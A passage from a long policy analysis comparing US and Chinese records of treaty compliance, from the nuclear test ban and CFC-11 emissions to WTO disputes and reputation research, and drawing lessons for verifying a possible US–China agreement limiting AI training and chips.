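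The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already operates 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring network. They record shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty provides on-site inspections to look for smaller explosions, but only once it takes effect. The senators who rejected the treaty because other countries might cheat therefore helped block inspections that could have looked for cheating.

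The United States and China have both voluntarily paused nuclear testing. The United States last tested in 1992, and China's last acknowledged test, its 45th, was in 1996. They may also have a legal duty not to test. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, holds that a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose already applies to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (2007) interprets the duty more narrowly, arguing that a signature does not commit the United States to a treaty's main terms, since that would bypass the Senate. The duty comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but not ratified, although it accepts much of that convention as customary law.

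### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva that China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests", including one on 22 June 2020. He said that China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and that its military had hidden the explosions by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. His statement is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

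The United States has for the first time directly accused China of breaking its test ban obligations, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). In 2019 the State Department said only that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, and did not conclude that they broke the ban.

On the day of the speech, the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. On 17 February, the CTBTO added that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level, and that it could not tell what caused them. Its estimated positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which fits a single explosion poorly, but such weak signals are hard to locate.

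Other evidence is just as inconclusive. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site, with a pattern that could fit an explosion. It cautioned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that public geological databases show no seismic event at the site that day.

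DiNanno's story is technically possible. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies that estimated a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes, well below the level at which the network can identify a cause. But DiNanno's speech included no yield for the 2020 test and no evidence that outsiders could examine.

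China called the charge "completely groundless". Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, relied on Floyd's first statement and accused Washington of "fabricating pretexts for its own resumption of nuclear tests", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Li inferred too much from the statement, because a network that identifies explosions above 500 tonnes cannot rule out smaller ones. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, noted in April that China had denied the charge without commenting on the two seismic events.

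The timing gives China some reason to suspect Washington's motives. On 30 October 2025, three months before the accusation, Trump announced that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that the government planned any nuclear explosions. DiNanno later said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests. New intelligence, or a decision to release old intelligence, could also explain the timing of the accusation.

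The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by early October 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September that the administration had taken no active steps towards a test that year, but that he believed the White House was still exploring its options. An American test would probably hurt the United States more than it helped, because China would have more to learn from a new round of testing. China has data from 45 past explosions, while the United States has data from over a thousand.

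The two governments may be moving towards checking each other's sites. In October CNN reported that officials had informally discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories and possibly test sites, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Washington and Moscow set a good precedent. In the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kilotonne limit on tests in a 1974 treaty that neither side had ratified. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later the Senate consented to the treaty by 98 votes to 0. Visits to Lop Nur could build confidence about future activity, but they would probably not settle what happened there in 2020.

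An AI agreement could easily stall in the same way. If every country with large data centres had to ratify it before inspections began, one reluctant government could leave the others with limits and no right to inspect. The agreement would be better if it took effect as soon as the United States and China had ratified it, with inspections starting the same day as the limits.

### Four ways to make an AI agreement

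An American president could make an AI agreement as a treaty, as an agreement approved by both houses of Congress, as an executive agreement, or as a political commitment. These options differ in how many votes they need and how easily a later president can reverse them.

A treaty needs more votes than other kinds of international agreement. Many treaties also require a separate law before American courts can apply them (Congressional Research Service, 2015). An AI treaty that limited private companies would almost certainly need one, so a president would have to win 67 senators and then the House. Even so, a later president could probably withdraw without Congress's approval by giving notice, as Bush and Trump did with the missile treaties. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could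 do the same for an AI treaty, though no court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional.

The United States joined the WTO by a vote of both houses. This route requires a simple majority in each, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. The bill that approves an agreement can also write its limits into American law. If a later president announced a withdrawal, the limits would still bind American companies until Congress repealed them, unless the bill let the president lift them.

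An executive agreement made on the president's authority alone needs no vote, and the next president can end it just as easily. It also gives the government little new power over companies. A 1961 law may rule out such an agreement on AI, because it calls for a treaty or an act of Congress when an agreement would limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". A cap on the models the military uses might well be such a limit. A political commitment is even easier to make and abandon, as the Iran nuclear deal showed.

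### Which kind lasts longest

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States should make nearly all its agreements with the approval of both houses of Congress. In her view, such agreements are more democratic because the House takes part. She also considers them more reliable because Congress approves the implementing law along with the agreement, and because it is harder for a president to withdraw unilaterally.

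The best data on how long American agreements last come from Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, a category that includes those approved by both houses of Congress. He attributes this to the political difficulty of getting the Senate's consent, which a president will seek only for a serious commitment. Koremenos (2019) explains that Nyarko counts an agreement as ended when it drops out of *Treaties in Force*, the government's published list, and that his result holds after he controls for factors such as which president was in office.

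The measure is limited because an agreement can leave the list after expiring on schedule or serving its purpose, and most of the agreements on it concern routine matters that no president would want to abandon. Presidents also tend to choose treaties when they already have broad support, so that support may explain an agreement's durability better than its legal form does.

To judge whether an American commitment would last, China would probably do better to look at the size and makeup of the vote than at the agreement's legal label. An AI law that passed with 70 senators from both parties would be more likely to last than one that passed with 51 from a single party. A president who had the votes could use both a treaty and a law. The treaty would make the commitment to Beijing, and the law would set the training limit for American companies and require Congress to approve any withdrawal.

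## Leaving, cheating, weak enforcement and non-ratification compared

A government can fail its partners by leaving an agreement openly, by secretly breaking it while claiming to keep it, by not making its own companies or local authorities obey it, or by signing a treaty and never ratifying it. Several of the ten cases fit none of these descriptions, because a government broke a rule in public, kept only part of a promise, or kept a promise late.

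| Kind of failure | Case | Who found out | How long it took | What the other side lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | ABM and INF treaties (US) | Washington announced it | No delay | Limits on American missiles and missile defences |
| Leaving | Iran nuclear deal (US) | Washington announced it | No delay | Most of Iran's oil exports |
| Leaving | Paris Agreement (US) | Washington announced it | No delay | American emissions cuts and data |
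| Non-ratification | Nuclear test ban (both) | Public from the start | No delay | The right to inspect test sites |
| Suspected cheating | Biological Weapons Convention (China) | American intelligence agencies | Unresolved since 1993 | Unknown |
| Suspected cheating | Hacking promise of 2015 (China) | Security companies and prosecutors | About three years | Trade secrets |
| Broken assurance | Spratly Islands (China) | A think tank with satellite images | 15 months | Military advantage near the islands |
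| Open breach | WTO rulings (US) | WTO panels and judges | Years of litigation | Trade, which Washington partly repaid to Brazil |
| Partial compliance | WTO commitments (China) | Trading partners and WTO panels | Usually three years or more | Sales in the meantime |
| Missed target | Phase One purchases (China) | Economists with trade statistics | Within a year | Expected exports |
| Changed measure | Carbon target for 2021–25 (China) | Outside analysts | Months at most | A stricter path to 2030 |
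| Late performance | Chemical weapons destruction (US) | Washington reported it | Known in advance | 11 more years with an American stockpile |

Partners learned of every exit immediately. They could see most of the trade breaches early, although getting a ruling and a remedy took years. Suspected cheating takes much longer to settle. For example, the United States has raised doubts about Chinese germ research for more than 30 years without resolving them.

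How much a country loses depends only loosely on whether its treaty partner leaves, cheats, enforces weakly or never ratifies. Iran lost more when the United States openly left the nuclear deal than most governments have lost from Chinese conduct they discovered late. Iran had already dismantled much of its nuclear programme, while a single president could withdraw the United States. Russia lost much less when the United States left the INF Treaty, because it was already deploying a missile the treaty banned.

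### Two different fears

People who distrust an AI agreement may fear that their partner will leave it, or that it will stay and cheat. The American exits are good evidence for the fear of leaving, as are the treaties that presidents signed without the votes to ratify them. Neither is evidence that Washington would cheat while it remained a party. The main American case relevant to cheating is the secret germ work that newspapers uncovered in 2001, and its legality is disputed.

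China's record is more relevant to cheating, but the evidence is weaker than American critics often suggest. No public evidence in the ten cases proves that China or the United States secretly broke a binding arms control treaty. The proven examples come from Moscow, which hid its germ weapons and, according to an American finding that NATO accepted, had a banned cruise missile.

The ten cases include no formal Chinese exit from a treaty. This is only modest evidence that China would stay in an AI agreement, because it has accepted few limits on weapons it wanted more of. A state can also remain a party to a treaty and ignore a ruling made under it, as China did in the South China Sea case.

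Each government tends to count the kind of treaty failure it commits less often. Chinese officials complain that the State Department's yearly review leaves out American withdrawals from treaties. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* raised a similar complaint about one edition, noting that the Trump administration had just withdrawn from the Open Skies Treaty and called an extension of New START unlikely. It also criticised the edition for offering little evidence.

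Leaving and cheating call for different protections. Long notice periods, reversible steps and broad votes in Congress limit the damage from leaving, while inspections and whistleblowers make cheating harder. Iran had accepted some of the most intrusive inspections anywhere, but they did not protect it when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

### Whether both are ruinous

Shortly before Trump's May 2026 trip to Beijing, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that the dangers of withdrawal and cheating are reason enough to sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* illustrates withdrawal with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around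 the treaty. For cheating, the paper cites the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The R Street Institute attributes both failures to the same causes: compliance was hard to verify, and parties could defect with little consequence. It argues that no count of model parameters tracks capability, that a lawful AI research programme looks just like an unlawful one, and that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It therefore recommends talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels such as the Cold War hotline, and warns negotiators against anything enforceable.

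The naval case doesn't fit this explanation well. Some navies, including Japan's, built cruisers heavier than they declared, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Japan also gave two years' notice before leaving, so its treaty limits lasted until the end of 1936. Those limits had restricted Japan to three fifths of the American battleship tonnage. The United States entered the late 1930s with too few ships partly because Congress had, through much of the period, paid for fewer warships than the treaties allowed.

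The germ weapons case is better evidence, though it shows the danger of having no inspections rather than the failure of inspections. The treaty also hurt the United States less than the argument implies. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature, so the United States would probably have had no such weapons in the 1970s anyway, and it mainly lost warning of the Soviet program.

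The R Street Institute accepts that secret cheating is worse than leaving openly, because the complying states don't see it coming. The harm from an open exit depends on how quickly the other states can resume what they gave up. If both countries kept their chips under monitoring, leaving an AI agreement would start a race from roughly equal positions, which would be dangerous but would not give the side that left a decisive lead. Secret training could, because the best Chinese and American models are only months apart. The institute is therefore right, and the value of an AI agreement would depend heavily on how soon inspectors could detect a breach.

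Scher and colleagues would count large stocks of chips, the closest thing AI has to tonnage, instead of parameters. Their method would miss a small team that found a much more efficient way to train, so the R Street Institute's objection still applies to research. But the institute considers only the risk of falling behind a rival. If an unrestrained race is itself dangerous, as Scher and colleagues believe, refusing every binding limit is also risky.

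### How far a suspicion should move anyone

An accusation is much weaker than proof, though people often treat it as nearly the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 governments cheat on some treaty. The chance that a given government cheats is then 20% before anyone looks.

Suppose investigators find ambiguous evidence, such as undeclared research that could be defensive, in 60% of governments that cheat and 30% of those that don't. If 200 of 1,000 governments cheat, 120 cheating governments and 240 honest ones would come under suspicion. A third of those 360 are cheating, so the evidence raises the chance that a government is cheating from 20% to 33%.

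Strong evidence, such as a photograph of a hidden weapons plant, might also turn up for 60% of cheats but for only 2% of honest governments, through error or forgery. Investigators would then find it against 120 cheats and 16 honest governments, so each of those governments would have an 88% chance of being a cheat. Both kinds of evidence turn up equally often among cheats, but the strong kind turns up less often among honest governments.

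When evidence is ambiguous, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 80% would move to 89% on the same undeclared research, and someone who began at 5% would reach only about 10%. Both would have reasoned correctly and still disagree, roughly as American hawks and Chinese officials do over the toxin research.

Three ambiguous findings would raise the chance of cheating from 20% to 67%, but only if they were independent. An allegation that the State Department repeats every year from the same intelligence is only one finding. If inspections that catch 60% of cheats found nothing, the chance of cheating would fall from 20% to about 9%. Without inspections, an honest government has no comparable way to show that it is complying.

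Proof of a breach may not show who was behind it. If an illegal factory is about as likely to exist under a government that protects it as under one that never noticed it, finding the factory does little to show which is the case. This problem arose when a banned gas began to reappear over eastern China.

### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to expand insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped making such gases by the mid-1990s, and developing countries stopped by 2010 with money from a shared fund. China joined in 1991 and reported that it had met the 2010 deadline.

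In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air about half as fast as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2013, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The most likely source was new manufacture in East Asia, according to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*.

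The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that works undercover, then approached Chinese foam makers through online marketplaces. Of the 21 companies that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Executives described this as common practice, according to the agency's *Blowing It* (2018). The agency attributed it to new building standards that had changed the requirements for insulation, and to the rising price of the legal substitute, which China was phasing out.

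Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located emissions by measuring the air at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan and tracing polluted air back along the wind. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The rise came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and made up at least 40–60% of the global increase. They found no significant rise in any other East Asian country they could observe, but there were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest of the global increase.

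At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates praised the *Nature* article but denounced the agency's "baseless accusations". Officials also denied any regulatory vacuum, according to Dialogue Earth. By November, Yang records, the delegation was describing its own monitoring system for these gases as "extremely weak". The environment ministry still disputed the scale of the problem the following May, when a spokesman said that earlier investigations had found no large-scale illegal use.

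Enforcement had already begun. China's own account, in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes two illegal plants that the ministry demolished in July 2018, one behind a seafood workshop. Officials inspected 1,172 companies that autumn and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. In 2019 they targeted carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, which only 16 plants in the country produced as a by-product. Supervisors watched all 16 every day from June, and the ministry ordered automatic meters for them. Manufacturers also offered informants up to 500,000 yuan.

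Eastern China's emissions fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–17 to about 5,000 by 2019, below the 7,200 recorded before the rise, according to NOAA (2021). The drop accounted for about 60% of the worldwide decline, with a wide margin of error. Emissions of two related chemicals rose and fell over the same period, which also suggests illegal production. Outsiders took about five years to notice the breach, and emissions then fell within about two years.

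### Factories or the state

The case that factories were evading the state is fairly strong, although nobody outside China saw either an order to make the gas or proof that no such order existed. The gas had no military value, and the savings went to small foam companies. In 2015, provincial inspectors found that a single Shandong company had made 1,102 tons in under a year. In 2017, the province's head of compliance published a trade journal article blaming cheap production and weak penalties, which a government running a secret programme would be unlikely to allow.

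Local protection is harder to rule out. Caixin reported that staff at a factory in Hebei said they were warned of central government inspections and hid their materials. Someone who knew the schedule was presumably passing it on. Beijing also had a record of the Shandong case three years before the scandal, so it had reason to look harder than it did.

Some scientists think the illegal production was smaller than the headlines implied. Hu Jianxin of Peking University doubted that the foam market was big enough to use so much of the gas. Caixin calculated that if only a tenth of the gas escapes, emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year would imply about 70,000 tonnes of use, more than China's quota for the legal substitute. In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (2025), a study with Chinese state funding, Liu, Duan and colleagues calculate that 25,000 tonnes of secret production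 a year could have added 3,000–8,000 tonnes of emissions.

Liu and colleagues also estimate that old foam in discarded refrigerators and demolished buildings could have raised China's emissions from 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes a year without any secret production. But old foam cannot easily explain the fall in emissions between 2017 and 2019. In their model, China's emissions drop by only about 1,000 tonnes over that period, while NOAA reports a decline of about 10,000 in the east of the country. Another estimate, for all of China, gives a drop of 3,000. Liu and colleagues accept that some illegal production took place.

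The Montreal Protocol's parties never had to decide who was to blame. Their handbook lists one non-compliance decision on China, UNEP's *Decision XVII/30*, which concerns other gases in 2004. China had to meet its production limit no matter who ran the factories, so who was to blame mattered less for China's legal obligation than for judging whether to trust Beijing again.

Later evidence is mostly favourable. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a lasting fall in emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11. China says it has phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances since 1991, more than half the total for all developing countries (Xinhua, *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify*, 2026). However, Yang notes that scientists detected rises in two other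 controlled gases in 2023 and 2024, which again drew suspicion to China.

### Missile parts and Li Fangwei

Beijing has been much less responsive over missile exports. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The promise was a political commitment with no verification. China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of 35 exporting countries that also has no verification. In 2022 the State Department found that China had failed to keep its promise (Rosa Hernández and Quinn 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). The department cited American sanctions on three Chinese entities for sales to Iran, North Korea or Syria, but gave no details of the sales. The public 2025 edition of its compliance report contains no finding on the subject.

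The best-known trader is Li Fangwei, also called Karl Lee, a businessman from Dalian. American officials describe him as a principal supplier of Iran's missile programme. The US Treasury sanctioned his company in 2006. Prosecutors in New York charged him in 2009 and again in 2014, when they accused him of using front companies to move payments through American banks. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. No American court has tried him. China's foreign ministry objected to Washington imposing its domestic law on Chinese companies and individuals.

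That objection has some merit, since an American sanction doesn't bind a Chinese trader in China, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its evidence Washington shared. But Beijing almost certainly knew about Li. The foam workshops hid from inspectors, and officials closed the ones they found. Li's name and company, by contrast, were public for eight years before the 2014 charges, and American prosecutors say he kept trading. Chinese officials most likely tolerated him for at least part of that time, even if nobody instructed him.

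### Washington and the State of Texas

The United States has also failed to make its own authorities obey a treaty. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate, but American police had often neglected to do so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled for Mexico over 51 of its citizens on death row and required American courts to review whether the lapse had harmed each defendant.

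President George W. Bush told state courts to comply in 2005. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, whom it had sentenced to death for murder. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international duty to follow the judgment. But it held by six votes to three that the judgment was not enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it enforceable by himself. Congress could have passed a law to enforce it but didn't, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

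In *Medellín*, the US federal government wanted to comply but lacked the legal power, and the reasons were public. In China the obstacles were informal, such as tip-offs and trivial fines, and the government removed most of them within about two years of the first exposure. The US federal government never closed the gap that *Medellín* revealed.

The gap would be easier to close for AI, because Congress has ample power to regulate companies that train models and sell chips, but it would have to use that power before an agreement took effect. If a president relied on a signature alone, a developer could sue, and a judge could suspend the limit and let the training continue.

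### Private laboratories and smuggled chips

Dodge and Hochberg expect American laboratories to obey an AI agreement and the Communist Party to make sure Chinese ones don't. The CFC-11 case suggests another possibility, in which Beijing wants compliance but local officials protect a company that brings jobs and prestige. American laboratories could evade a limit too, for instance by classifying part of a large training run as something else.

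The size of an undeclared operation would help outsiders judge whether the government was complicit. A foam workshop could plausibly escape Beijing's notice for years. A data centre with 10,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a small town and needs a grid connection and permits. If inspectors found an undeclared one in either country, official complicity would be a much better explanation than it was for the foam.

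Chip smuggling is closer to the foam trade. American export rules forbid the sale of many advanced chips to China without a licence, and Chinese buyers who get them through middlemen break American law rather than a promise by Beijing. The United States is partly responsible for the failure to stop the shipments. In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

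At the price Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, or fewer if smugglers charged more. If each chip sustained about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they could reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. A single smuggling ring could therefore supply enough hardware for a breach without any government's involvement. Under an AI agreement, the United States would have to stop such chips from leaving its monitored stock, and China would have to find any that arrived.

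China's treatment of carbon tetrachloride is a useful model. Officials could not find every workshop that used the chemical, but they could guard the 16 plants that produced it. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could similarly register each chip at the factory and track it from there. This would do little about chips already sold, and governments would need informants and rewards to find those.

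The ozone case also suggests a procedure for suspected sites. The Environmental Investigation Agency gave Chinese officials the names of companies before it published them, and Beijing later asked scientists to notify governments privately in the same way. Under an AI agreement, one government could name a suspected site in confidence, and the other would have 14 days to inspect it with the accuser's experts present. A government whose companies had deceived it would have good reason to accept the inspection. If the accused government refused, or if the same smuggler were still trading a year later, its partner could reasonably stop treating the breach as weak enforcement.

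## Whether a state's record predicts what it will do next

A government that catches its partner breaking one agreement has to decide how far to distrust the partner's other promises. Most people who cite the American and Chinese records assume that past conduct is a good guide to future conduct. Scholars who have tested that assumption on debts, currencies, alliances and treaties disagree about how far a record in one field applies to another, and some doubt that a record matters much at all.

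### One reputation, several or none

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, argued in *How International Law Works* (2008) that states obey international law largely to protect their reputation. By reputation he meant others' judgements of how a state met its past legal obligations, which they use to predict whether it will meet the next one. Brewster's *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009) reports that Guzman compared the damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, because the damage is greatest in the field where the breach happened and weaker in more distant fields. On this view, China's conduct in trade should make Washington somewhat warier of a Chinese promise on AI, and the American exits from the Paris Agreement should make Beijing somewhat warier of an American one.

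Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, pointed out that the same state often keeps its agreements much better in one field than in another, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. They imagined a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a website. A stranger might conclude that he is untrustworthy, but a neighbour who has known him for years would conclude only that he is bad at programming, and would still let him look after the house. In their theory, a breach should lower other states' expectations only for agreements that become burdensome for similar reasons and that the offending state values no more than the one it broke.

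An AI limit would become hard to keep when military rivalry sharpened or a technical breakthrough seemed close. By this reasoning, the American exit from the INF Treaty is a better guide to what each state would do under an AI agreement than the dispute with Antigua over gambling, and China's conduct in the Spratly Islands is a better guide than its soybean purchases. Even the Spratly case would be a poor guide if Beijing valued an AI agreement more than good relations with its maritime neighbours.

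Daryl Press, an American political scientist, gave the past much less weight. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005) he used government documents to study how leaders judged their opponents during crises. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave Western troops six months to leave West Berlin, let the deadline pass, and later repeated the threat. Press found that American and British officials took him more seriously even though he had not followed through, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. He concluded that leaders look mainly at whether an opponent has the power to act and enough at stake to do it. Press studied threats in crises, when leaders have days to decide, and a record might count for more in a treaty negotiation that lasts years.

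Jonathan Mercer, another political scientist, studied the crises before the First World War in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that people tend to explain a rival's bad behaviour by its character and its good behaviour by its circumstances. If he is right, neither government could easily earn a good reputation with the other. An American hawk would attribute China's compliance with WTO rulings to self-interest and its rejection of the South China Sea ruling to its character. A Chinese strategist could treat the American record the same way.

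In a May 2024 experiment, 1,515 American adults read an invented scenario in which either China or Japan announced a huge military build-up. Some were also told that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This cut the share who said they would believe the country's future promises by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 points for Japan, an American ally. But it did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government. People may therefore still want to make a deal with a rival whose promises they distrust.

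### Money, debts and withdrawals

Statistical studies can use data from many countries and years to test whether legal promises change what governments do. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the Fund rarely punishes a breach. Simmons argued that governments keep the promise mainly because investors and traders would lose confidence in them if they broke it.

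Simmons's data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, against 76% for the others. After allowing for other differences, she found that accepting the article made a country up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. Governments also complied more when their neighbours did and when they had a reputation for the rule of law at home.

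von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the four years before they accepted the article. By then they already behaved like countries that had accepted it, so the promise could not have been what changed them. She compared the problem to testing a drug by letting patients choose whether to take it. People who choose the drug differ from people who don't, and a simple comparison confuses that difference with the drug's effect.

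Von Stein therefore estimated the decision to join and the later conduct together, in a model that allowed hidden traits, such as a government's commitment to open markets, to influence both. She found that the legal promise had little effect of its own and that the selection effect explained most of the good behaviour. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal, comparing countries that had joined with similar ones that had not, and still found that the promise made a difference. Von Stein's approach could also understate the treaty's influence, because the Fund generally would not let a country accept the article until it had removed its restrictions, and some governments may have removed them in order to qualify.

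The dispute matters less for predicting whether states will comply than for explaining why they do. If a government kept a promise because the promise suited it, its good record still predicts its conduct until circumstances change and the promise no longer suits it. China's early climate targets are an example of a promise that suited the government making it.

The Fund's admission practice would be worth copying in an AI agreement. If both governments had to declare their chips and put a large share of them under monitoring before the agreement took effect, a government that did not intend to comply would have to reveal that early or accept much of the burden of compliance anyway.

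The strongest evidence that records matter comes from lending. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of government borrowing, Michael Tomz found that investors charged untested governments more, then charged them less as they repaid. Governments that defaulted in good times suffered more than those that defaulted in a depression, and governments that kept paying through a depression, as Argentina did in the 1930s, surprised investors and gained their confidence. By the same logic, China's failure to buy enough American goods during a pandemic should count against it less than its long delay over Visa's licence.

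Lending is an unusually favourable case, though, because governments borrow repeatedly, the terms are clear, and a doubtful lender can ask for a higher interest rate. A government that doubts its partner will keep to an AI limit cannot charge for the extra risk in the same way, although it can ask for more inspections.

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, used the United Nations' treaty records for 1945 to 2010 to identify 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty. He compared how often the remaining members and outside countries joined new agreements with that state before and after it left. The remaining members joined 7.9% fewer of these agreements in the following seven years. Outside countries did not change their behaviour, even though they also knew about the exit. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation in other fields, but leaving a human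 rights or environmental treaty did not.

These results fit Guzman's theory poorly, since he would expect every government to learn from a public exit. Schmidt's explanation is that governments react to what they have suffered themselves. If so, the American exits from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement should have hurt cooperation with China more than the exits from the ABM and INF treaties, which China never joined. Yet Chinese officials emphasize the missile treaties, perhaps because China benefited from their limits or because citing those exits makes a good argument. The effect Schmidt found is also modest. The 7.9% fall is an average across routine and important treaties, so one can't infer from it how Beijing would treat a single agreement on which its security depended.

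Leaving a treaty can also make it harder to return. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) reports that, in surveys in the United States and Argentina, people who expected their own country to leave the Paris Agreement supported it less. When the researchers questioned some of the Americans again just after President Trump announced the second withdrawal in January 2025, Republican support had fallen by 9.3 points. News of the American exit had no meaningful effect on Argentine support. The surveys measured support for agreements, not trust in the country that left. They suggest that a president who abandoned an AI agreement would probably turn many of his own voters against it, making it harder for a successor to rejoin.

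### When governments change

Brewster objects that scholars usually write about a state's reputation as if the state were a person with one memory and one set of plans, when a succession of governments makes its decisions. A president two years from leaving office has little reason to protect a reputation that will mainly help his successors. She adds that a secure dictator may think further ahead, but one who fears losing power may not think ahead at all.

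Governments change, so foreign observers also have to decide what to blame for a breach. Brewster's example is the American treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay under President George W. Bush. If others blamed his administration, a new president could repair the damage quickly. If they blamed American voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the great freedom the constitution gives any president in foreign affairs, repair might take a change in the law or decades of better practice.

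The American exit from the Iran deal can be read in the same three ways. In 2018 a Chinese official could have attributed it to Trump, but that explanation became less convincing after voters chose him again in 2024. Any president can also give notice under a withdrawal clause. All the American withdrawals among the ten cases came under Republican presidents, although Republicans had also negotiated two of the treaties the US left, ABM and INF. The party in the White House therefore predicts withdrawal better than the party that signed.

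Scholars have long debated whether democracies keep their word better than other governments. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies had lasted longer than other alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds found that when war came between 1816 and 1944, allies honoured their promises about three quarters of the time. Democracies broke them less often than other governments, but major powers broke them more often than smaller states. Governments whose power or political institutions had changed since they made the alliance were also more likely to break it.

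In a more specific test published in 2009, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that non-democracies were more likely to violate an alliance when a new leader depended on different groups in society from the previous leader. Such changes made little difference in democracies, presumably because courts, legislatures and voters restrained the new leader.

This contradicts the common belief that China's one-party system can keep long promises while America's elections make its promises worthless. But the evidence only partly applies, because alliances are agreements between friends and the study was about violations, whereas the United States usually leaves treaties lawfully. China has also had no change of ruling party since 1949. The nearest equivalent would be a change of faction at the top, as when Deng Xiaoping's group displaced Mao Zedong's heirs in the late 1970s and reversed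 much of their policy. Xi Jinping is 73 and has no public successor, so an AI agreement meant to last for decades would have to survive at least one handover at the top.

### Hong Kong's fifty years

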